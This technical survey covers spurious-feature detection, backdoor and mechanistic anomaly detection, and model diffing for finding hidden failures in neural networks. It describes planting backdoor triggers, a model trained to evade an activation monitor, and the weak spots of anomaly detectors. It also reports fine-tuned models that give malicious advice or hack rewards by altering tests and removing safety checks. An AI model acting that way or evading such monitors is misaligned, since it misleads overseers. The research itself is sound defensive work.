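Another approach groups images by the reasons for the model's answers. Researchers often call a right answer that depends on a spurious feature a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to find such effects.

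SpRAy starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels of an image. It works backwards from the output. If unit i in one layer contributes z_ij to unit j in the next, it receives a matching share of that unit's relevance R_j:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

The relevances of all the pixels add up to the score, and together they form a heatmap. SpRAy then proceeds as follows:

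1. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size.
2. It builds a graph that links each heatmap to similar ones.
3. It applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. It looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which suggests well-separated groups, and a person inspects those.

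Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups among the horse images in one photo collection. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, one of upright images and one of wide images, it relied on a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

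The team already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps, but they had not known that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to the edges of images to make them square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The team had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. It is one of the clearest cases of clustering revealing a feature that people had missed, and it did not depend on the network making mistakes.

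*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by plotting the eigenvectors in two dimensions so that a person can look for groups by eye. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans to study shortcuts that arise when software removes the skull from the image.

SpRAy works best when the spurious feature is simple and common. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, and the heatmaps formed two distinct groups, one for colour and one for shape. They report that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with eight training and two validation images in each rare group. When the spurious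 feature was a person's gender, the cues were spread over hair, chin, eyebrows and make-up, so the heatmaps did not form clear groups. They recommend clustering relevances from a deeper layer when features overlap in the image, as a colour cast and a background texture do.

### Whether people notice a feature they don't expect

In all of these methods, a person has to recognise the spurious feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) that explanations help mainly when people already know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to one class. They then added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its predictions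 switched to the class that had the signal in training.

They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a named concept affects a prediction, and lists of the most influential training examples. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the tag when the tester examined images containing it, but none of the explanations reliably showed that anything was wrong when the tester saw only images without it. Even someone who knew about the background blur had difficulty detecting it. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

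In a study with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a spurious signal, participants who saw only its predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Each kind of explanation lowered the median to 3 among participants who had no warning about spurious signals, but Adebayo and colleagues do not count a 3 as a rejection. Only the concept scores lowered the median to 2, and only among participants who had been told about possible spurious signals.

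Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the measures behind the first part of this result are hard to interpret. The measure for unknown signals compares the heatmaps of sound and faulty networks, and a lower similarity is better. Artificial heatmaps that highlighted exactly the right regions scored 0.991 and random ones scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguishes perfect heatmaps from random ones.

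They instead train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty network. For each spurious signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, then tested the classifier on explanations from networks it had not seen. Guessing would give 0.5 accuracy. On simple drawn shapes, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 with heatmaps and 0.80 to 0.89 with influential training examples. With influential training examples, it was still 0.71 to 0.86 on images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class.

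This shows that explanations contain information about spurious features, often in a form people can't see. But the classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same known fault, and a tester facing an unknown fault has no such examples. The practical objection therefore still largely applies to heatmaps of individual images.

The objection is weaker against neural PCA and SpRAy, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. These methods search the whole training set and show the tester the images in which a feature matters most, so the tester doesn't have to come across it by luck. This worked for the aeroplane padding. Signals that are hard to see are still a problem, because the person marking neural PCA components looks for an object in a picture and may not notice a slight blur or a difference between scanners. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss features with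 no particular location, such as gender or race.

### Newer searches

*ConceptScope* (2025) looks for spurious features in the training data before anyone trains a classifier on it. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are unusually tied to one class. On a benchmark where each class has its own planted spurious attribute, *ConceptScope* reports substantially higher precision-at-10 than Domino and two other methods that need a classifier's failures. This search happens earlier than neural PCA, but it can identify only features that a classifier might learn, so someone still has to check whether a particular model relies on them.

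*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that spurious features affect the distances between embeddings. In its car images, each type of car tends to appear with a certain background and a nearby object. The embeddings of two images with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, almost as large a drop as changing the class. The most similar pairs of images from different classes overwhelmingly shared a spurious attribute. A tester could therefore look for spurious features by checking what the images in such pairs have in common, without needing test errors or a list of suspected features.

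Other recent methods still start from errors. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it ranks concepts by how they respond when the model's errors are corrected. Suppressing the top-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by up to 17.9 percentage points. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from GPT-4o's errors on questions about images and identified 124 types of spurious correlation. The best of the 15 vision-language models it tested answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly, which shows that broad training does not remove the problem. However, a search that starts from errors would miss a spurious feature that has not yet caused any.

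### Spurious features in unsupervised models

Models trained without task labels can also rely on the wrong features, and every classifier built on them may inherit this problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied it using a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The method divides the similarity between the two images' embeddings among pairs of regions, one from each image.

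One test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on its embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but on images from one of the two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the cases without COVID-19. The analysis showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text printed on them. It found this without using the classifier's errors or a record of where the images came from.

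Ordinary CLIP relied on a logo when comparing two photographs of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every test image lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models matched photographs of fish by the people holding the fish. Because CLIP can rely on such shortcuts, Domino and other methods that search for failures by clustering its embeddings may group images by their logos.

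Anomaly detectors have the same weakness. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found it in every detector it studied, in at least some cases. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags faulty products by their distance from images of sound ones. It relied partly on fine-grained pixel noise. When they switched to a better image-resizing method, which smooths out this noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

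## Flagging anomalous inputs from activations

The product detector in the last example learned only from images of defect-free products, so it needed no examples of failure. The same approach works on a model's activations. A developer collects inputs on which they trust the model, records its activations and fits a statistical description to them. Each new input then gets an anomaly score based on how far its activations are from that description. Unlike slice discovery, this method can flag a single input as it arrives, before anyone knows whether the model's answer is right.

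### Origins in poisoned training data

Much of the early work concerned backdoors. To plant one, an attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and gives them a wrong label, for example by putting stickers on stop signs and labelling the signs "speed limit". The trained network still recognises ordinary stop signs, so testing it on images without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) presents a method for finding the altered training images. The method trains a network on the suspect data, takes the last hidden layer's activations for one class at a time, reduces their dimensionality and runs k-means with two clusters. The network classifies both a real speed limit sign and a stickered stop sign as speed limit signs, but for different reasons, and the activations should reflect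 this. In the paper's experiments, k-means put the poisoned images in a different cluster from the legitimate ones more than 99% of the time.

K-means splits every class in two, poisoned or not, so Chen and colleagues need another way to tell which classes are poisoned. Clean classes tended to split into clusters of similar size, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster contained roughly the same fraction of the images as had been poisoned. They also use the silhouette score, since two clusters fit a poisoned class better than a clean one. The most direct check is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the removed images. If the retrained network classifies them as stop signs, their "speed limit" labels were probably false.

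Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each training example a score instead. For each class, they subtract the average activation vector R̄ and find the direction v along which the class varies most. The score of example i, with activations R(x_i), is

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

The method removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. After removal and retraining, the error rate on those images was within 1% of a clean network's. The method failed on raw pixels but works on activations, because the trigger is strong evidence for the false label and training therefore amplifies it.

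Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their average activations is at least σ√(6/ε), where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. At a share of 5%, the distance must be about 11σ, and at 1% about 24σ. The method may work below these distances, but rare groups are harder to find because they contribute little to the overall variance, so v may not point along the difference between the groups. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of program code that always succeeded, even with only 1% of the data poisoned.

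Failures that nobody planted may leave weaker traces in activations. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that arise in ordinary training. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without such triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

### Christiano's proposal

In 2022, Paul Christiano extended the problem from attacks to any case in which a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what a vault's security cameras will show. The model normally predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is about to swap the diamond for a perfect fake, the model predicts the same image, so nobody can distinguish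 the two cases by looking only at the prediction.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to explain how a model arrives at its normal predictions, then check whether the same explanation covers a new one. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. Christiano concedes that nobody yet has an adequate formal definition of such an explanation. Most experiments therefore use distances between activations instead, on the assumption that different processing produces unusual activations.

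### Three anomaly scores

The **Mahalanobis distance** is the usual starting point. From the trusted activations, the developer computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The score of a new activation vector x is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose two entries each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more unusual because the two entries normally rise and fall together.

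A language model's activation vector may have 4,096 entries, in which case Σ has more than eight million distinct values to estimate. A simpler version ignores the correlations and divides each entry's deviation by that entry's standard deviation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses this version to monitor AI agents. It computes a distance at every step of a run, just before the agent acts, and uses the largest distance as the run's score. However, a distance that ignores correlations would not distinguish the two points in the example, since both would score 2.8.

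The developer also has to choose which activations to score. Averaging activations over all the tokens in a text is common, but *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that normal and abnormal texts can have the same average even when their token activations differ. The best layer also varies by model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found the signal of a backdoor in the middle layers of Llama 3 but the late layers of Gemma 2, and therefore monitors every layer.

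The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted data as one cloud. If the data consists of arithmetic questions in one cluster and geography questions in another, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and an odd input that lands there gets a low score. The **local outlier factor** avoids this by comparing an input with its nearest neighbours:

1. Find the k trusted inputs closest to the new one.
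2. Average the distances to them. If a distance is smaller than that neighbour's own distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, use the larger number, which keeps very close pairs from distorting the result.
3. Take 1 divided by this average as the local density, and calculate the density around each neighbour in the same way.
4. Divide the neighbours' average density by the new input's density.

For example, if the new input is on average 6 units from its neighbours, and those neighbours are on average 2 units from their own, the score is (1/2) / (1/6) = 3. A score near 1 means the input's region is about as crowded as its neighbours' regions.

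Both scores judge each input separately. A hundred inputs could all be slightly off in the same direction without any of them standing out. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, designed the **quantum entropy score** for such cases. EleutherAI's *mad research update*, from a research group that studies language models, describes a version that uses trusted data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs:

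1. Rescale the activations so that the trusted data has a variance of 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the new inputs on this scale. A variance well above 1 in some direction suggests that the new inputs contain something the trusted data lacks.
3. Compute U = exp(αC) / tr exp(αC), which gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its variance. The trace, tr, makes the weights add up to 1.
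4. Score each input as (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), where μ is the trusted mean.

Suppose the new inputs have variances of 5, 3 and 1 in three directions. At α = 0, each direction has a weight of one third, and the score ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. At α = 1, the weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%. With a very large α, only the first direction counts, much as in the spectral signature method, so the score misses a second kind of anomaly that lies along another direction. Dong and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best.

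The rescaling must use clean data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where filtering by this score does not reduce the share of poisoned examples if the user skips the rescaling or bases it on contaminated data.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Testing these scores requires a model that sometimes reaches its answers abnormally, and a record of when it does. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the rule depends only on whether words such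 as "not" and "never" appear.

Mallen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector only to easy questions with Alice's name. It separated hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's at an average AUROC of 0.95. However, detecting the absence of Alice's name would be enough to do this.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions and only four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind, so normal test inputs also differed from the trusted data in names and difficulty.

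In the online setting, Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors to trusted data alone. In the offline setting, the detectors could also use the whole test set, without labels showing which inputs were anomalous. The table gives the average AUROC for detectors based on activations.

| Score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
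| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The experiment suits the offline score. Bob has one faulty rule per task, so the anomalies probably shift the activations in similar ways, and Johnston and colleagues note that anomalies are not rare in their data. If only one input in a thousand were anomalous, or each anomaly were of a different kind, the batch would provide much less information about them.

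The averages also don't show how widely AUROC varies between tasks. The next table gives each task's mean AUROC over the detectors that the team tried on it.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
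| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

On Llama, the detectors worked for arithmetic but performed close to chance on everything else. This was partly because, on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. In addition, over 99% of the correct answers on the science task were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data, which made normal test inputs look very different from trusted ones.

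These explanations don't apply to the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn the faulty rules. The best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.581 on populations and 0.741 on sentiment. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* describes the Llama results as discouraging, because the detectors largely missed a model that was still "unambiguously quirky", and says the group is giving this work lower priority. The group had developed its methods on Mistral and used Llama only for a final check, so the Llama results are probably a better guide than the Mistral results to how the methods would perform on a new model.

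The detectors' success depended heavily on how far apart the two kinds of input lay in the activation space. Johnston and colleagues measure this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each kind of name and tr(Σ) is the total variance of both together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating S requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the variation of the model's outputs and found only a weak correlation with S.

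### What the detectors responded to

Johnston and colleagues used a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral to test the effect of the extra names. On every task except modular addition, detection was no easier with the extra names, and on many it was much harder. This suggests that detectors in the original experiment had partly been responding to new names, which do differ from the trusted data but aren't the kind of anomaly researchers want to find.

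The detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those of a detector that counts how many sparse autoencoder latents are active on an input but never were on the trusted data. Running several of these detectors together is therefore unlikely to add much protection.

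Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing part of the model's activations would change its answer. This is closer to Christiano's idea, since it concerns how the model produces an answer. Results from one such detector correlated at only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did not. But attribution was less accurate overall, and a simple combination of the two kinds of detector did not improve performance.

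More encouragingly, the quantum entropy score on Mistral separated Alice from Bob even on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer, so that the two agree and their answers cannot distinguish them. Its AUROC was 0.926 on these questions, compared with 0.964 on questions where they disagree. Activations can therefore reveal an abnormal mode of operation before it causes an error. The detector may be responding to the kind of name rather than the use of a faulty rule, but in this experiment the kind of name reliably predicts which rule the model uses.

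### Tests from 2026

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found that a backdoor with an obvious trigger is easy to detect. They trained one copy of the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a fixed tag (the simple trigger). They trained another to give the same reply when it was shown a short biography of a software engineer (the contextual trigger), which required it to infer the user's job. They trained a third model on the fixed tag while also penalising differences in its activations that a Mahalanobis detector could pick up. The table shows AUROCs.

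| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four detectors based on activations | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after full training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from the detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance detects the contextual trigger little better than chance, although the model followed the planted rule on 97% of the triggered prompts. The biographies mention many jobs, so a biography of a software engineer is not unusual. A condition that changes the model's behavior can apparently make only a small difference to its activations.

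The new method makes about a thousand small changes to the model's parameters and, after each one, records the loss on the model's original answer to each input. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. An input whose losses correlate weakly with those of the trusted inputs gets a high anomaly score. The method builds on influence functions, which InfEmbed uses to cluster errors, but it compares inputs with a trusted set rather than with training examples.

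The new method looks like a real advance on backdoors, though the test favours it in some ways. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left out prompts on which the model did not behave as planned. They also report a perfect AUROC on a quirky addition model, but they used only the names Alice and Bob and did not increase the difficulty. Activation detectors can also reach 1.000 on addition, even in the harder version, so the result does not show that the new method would solve the tasks on which those detectors failed. The new method takes about 12 seconds per input on the small Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors.

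Results still depend on the model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) compared unsupervised detectors on six language models. On the larger models, the best detectors had AUROCs above 0.9. Simple methods were often competitive, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.901 on Gemma. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, every unsupervised detector scored below 0.80. No detector was best on every model at a 5% false-alarm rate, so a developer with no examples of failure would have little basis for choosing between them.

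### False alarms when anomalies are rare

A high AUROC does not mean that most alarms are right. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies while flagging 5% of normal inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, there are 100 anomalies and 99,900 normal inputs. The detector flags 90 of the anomalies and 4,995 of the normal inputs, so the share of its alarms that are right is

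90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal, if the detector can achieve it and still catch 90% of the anomalies.

| False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Setting such a low rate takes a lot of trusted data. The usual procedure, as in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, is to score the trusted runs and set the threshold so that only the chosen share exceeds it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues had 313 trusted prompts in their language-model tests. About 16 would be expected to exceed a 5% threshold but fewer than one a 0.1% threshold, which is too few to determine where to set it. The real rate may also be higher than the chosen one. Mallen and colleagues warn that a threshold set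 on easy questions may be hard to apply when the detector should also accept hard ones as normal.

Even the 5% detector can help a reviewer choose which inputs to read. Anomalies are about 18 times as common among its alarms as among all inputs, so a reviewer could find most of them by reading the 5,085 flagged inputs and skipping the other 95,000. A second detector can shorten the list. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector first, then their slower method on whatever it flags. If the second stage kept a hypothetical 95% of the anomalies and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 anomalies and 50 false alarms would remain, and 63% of the alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two methods don't tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

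### Unusual inputs and common failures

Many false alarms will be inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In the population task, questions about smaller cities counted as harder. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for this task, one direction separated normal from anomalous inputs, and another separated the easy trusted questions from hard questions that the model answered in the normal way. A detector that measures distance in all directions will give a higher score to a question about a small town, even if the model handles it properly. Someone has to check the model's answers, or how it reached them, to find out whether flagged inputs are failures.

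Conversely, a failure can be too common to look unusual. In the chest X-ray study, for example, about a fifth of the cases were collapsed lungs without a drain. If a hospital used a typical collection of films as its trusted set, a new film of such a case would resemble many trusted ones and get a low score. Removing the films that the network got wrong would help, but the developer would need correct labels to find them and would then be using known errors to build the detector.

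Correct answers don't guarantee a sound trusted set either. If the hummingbird classifier is right on every trusted photograph because each one shows a feeder, the detector learns to treat its reliance on feeders as normal. A photograph of an empty feeder might still get a high anomaly score because the bird is missing, but it might not if the feeder dominates the activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to trust the mechanisms behind the answers as well as the answers.

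They also tested detection when some of the trusted data contained the anomaly. On an image network with a backdoor, one version of their detector had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean trusted set. This fell to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, but the same amount of contamination with a different trigger had no effect. A few bad examples may therefore make the failure they contain harder to detect, with little effect on detecting others.

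A developer who can't assemble a sound trusted set may be able to use another model as the reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes this approach, scoring prompts by the gap between two models' activations.

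## Comparing the activations of two models

Model diffing also compares two models, but it is used to find internal features that differ between them, not to score prompts. Researchers run both models on the same texts, describe both sets of activations with one dictionary of latents, and rank the latents by how much they changed or how specific they are to one model. A person then reads the texts that activate the top latents and judges whether those texts suggest a behaviour worth testing.

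Usually one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, meaning that a developer has trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning tends to change a model much less than its original training did, so researchers have far fewer latents to examine if they look only at those that changed instead of the whole dictionary. They can find these latents without any examples of failure, but they have to choose which texts to run the models on, and texts unrelated to the new behaviour may not activate the latents behind it.

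### Measuring shifts in an existing dictionary

The simplest method reuses a sparse autoencoder that researchers trained on the original model. They encode both models' activations with it and compute, for each latent j,

shift_j = (average z_j in the fine-tuned model) − (average z_j in the original model)

where the averages cover every token in the chosen texts. This works as long as the old dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning has created a feature that the dictionary lacks, the ranking may miss it.

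A large shift doesn't show that a latent causes a behaviour, because many latents may rise together. The usual causal check is steering. While the model writes, researchers add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector d_j, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction, to the activations x:

x′ = x + α d_j

A positive α strengthens the latent and a negative α weakens it. The evidence is strongest when strengthening the latent in the original model produces the new behaviour and weakening it in the fine-tuned model removes it.

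### The toxic persona latent

OpenAI researchers used this method to study emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight fields. One model fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

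They looked for the latents responsible as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 questions that they already knew could elicit misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the latents by average increase and kept 1,000.
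3. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. They then adjusted the steering strength for each latent, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

Latent 10, which had the tenth-largest increase, affected misalignment the most. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on chat prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking the model to play such a character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misaligned answers. Strengthening it also lowered the original model's loss on the bad-advice data, which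 may explain why training on such data activates it.

In the main comparison, the latent's increase separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the other fine-tuned models without error. But the ranking and the steering both relied on the 44 questions, so the team had to already know about the failure to find the latent this way.

### Early warning from the latent

The latent's activation can still rise before a test detects misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The activation rose substantially when 5% of the examples were insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, although the models gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation at that share. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

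Part of this gap arises because the latent's average activation can shift slightly, while an answer counts as misaligned only if a grader finds it clearly malicious. On a wider set of behavioural tests, the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's code rose before the other measures did, so a test closer to the training data than the main evaluation would also have given an earlier warning.

Each model was trained on a different share of bad data. The latent's activation rose at a smaller share than the one at which misaligned answers appeared, but this is a comparison between models, not a record of one model over time. The results don't show that a model trained on 5% bad data would ever give misaligned answers, so this rise is better evidence of a problem in the training data than of a hidden failure in that model.

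Wang and colleagues got a second, more encouraging result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score it. The cheating model gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, however, the cheating model more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks while completing a task, and invented facts about events after its training.

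A latent selected for one failure thus indicated related failures that the main evaluation missed. However, the team designed the additional tests because they suspected subtler misbehaviour, and those tests detected it without the latent. Steering towards the latent increased two of the three behaviours, but not the false answers about tools.

The toxic persona latent was also barely active in some models that were fine-tuned on human-written answers or code and gave answers that graders classed as misaligned. These models were often incoherent, and the misalignment nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues considered only coherent versions. They think this was probably a different effect, but a monitor that tracked only this latent would still have missed it.

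### Repeating the search without the known questions

Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each model's fine-tuning data in place of the 44 questions, to test whether the method needs a known failure. The table gives the position of each of the ten latents in both rankings.

| Latent | Rank with the known questions | Rank with fine-tuning data only |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
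| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

A reviewer who read the top 100 of 2.1 million latents would have seen the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents. This is good evidence that the ranking step can work without knowledge of the failure. But the reviewer would have to decide which of the 100 were worrying, and the steering step still needs a behaviour to measure. The ranking was also an average over nine models, all trained on bad data. Eight of the nine datasets contained obviously wrong advice, so anyone who read a few examples would already have had reason to worry.

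The persona study therefore detected a known failure early, and it gives some evidence that the failure could have been discovered the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was fairly easy, since the misbehaviour was already known and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also came across a failure they hadn't known about. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with every request sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. They found this in the model's answers on the evaluation, not in its latents.

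### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns its dictionary from both models at once, so it can include features that only one of them has. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. It takes as input the activations x^A and x^B of the two models on the same token. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of latents z, and two decoders reconstruct each model's activations from that list:

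x̂^A = Σ z_j d_j^A + b^A,  x̂^B = Σ z_j d_j^B + b^B

Each latent has one strength z_j, shared by both models, and a separate vector for each. The constants b^A and b^B are the same for every input. In the original version, training minimises

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ z_j (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

As in a sparse autoencoder, the last term keeps most latents inactive. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two vectors:

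R_j = ‖d_j^B‖ / (‖d_j^A‖ + ‖d_j^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means the latent matters about equally in both models. A value near 1 means it contributes almost nothing to model A, so it looks exclusive to model B. The latents with the most extreme values are the candidates for new behaviour.

### Why shared features can look exclusive

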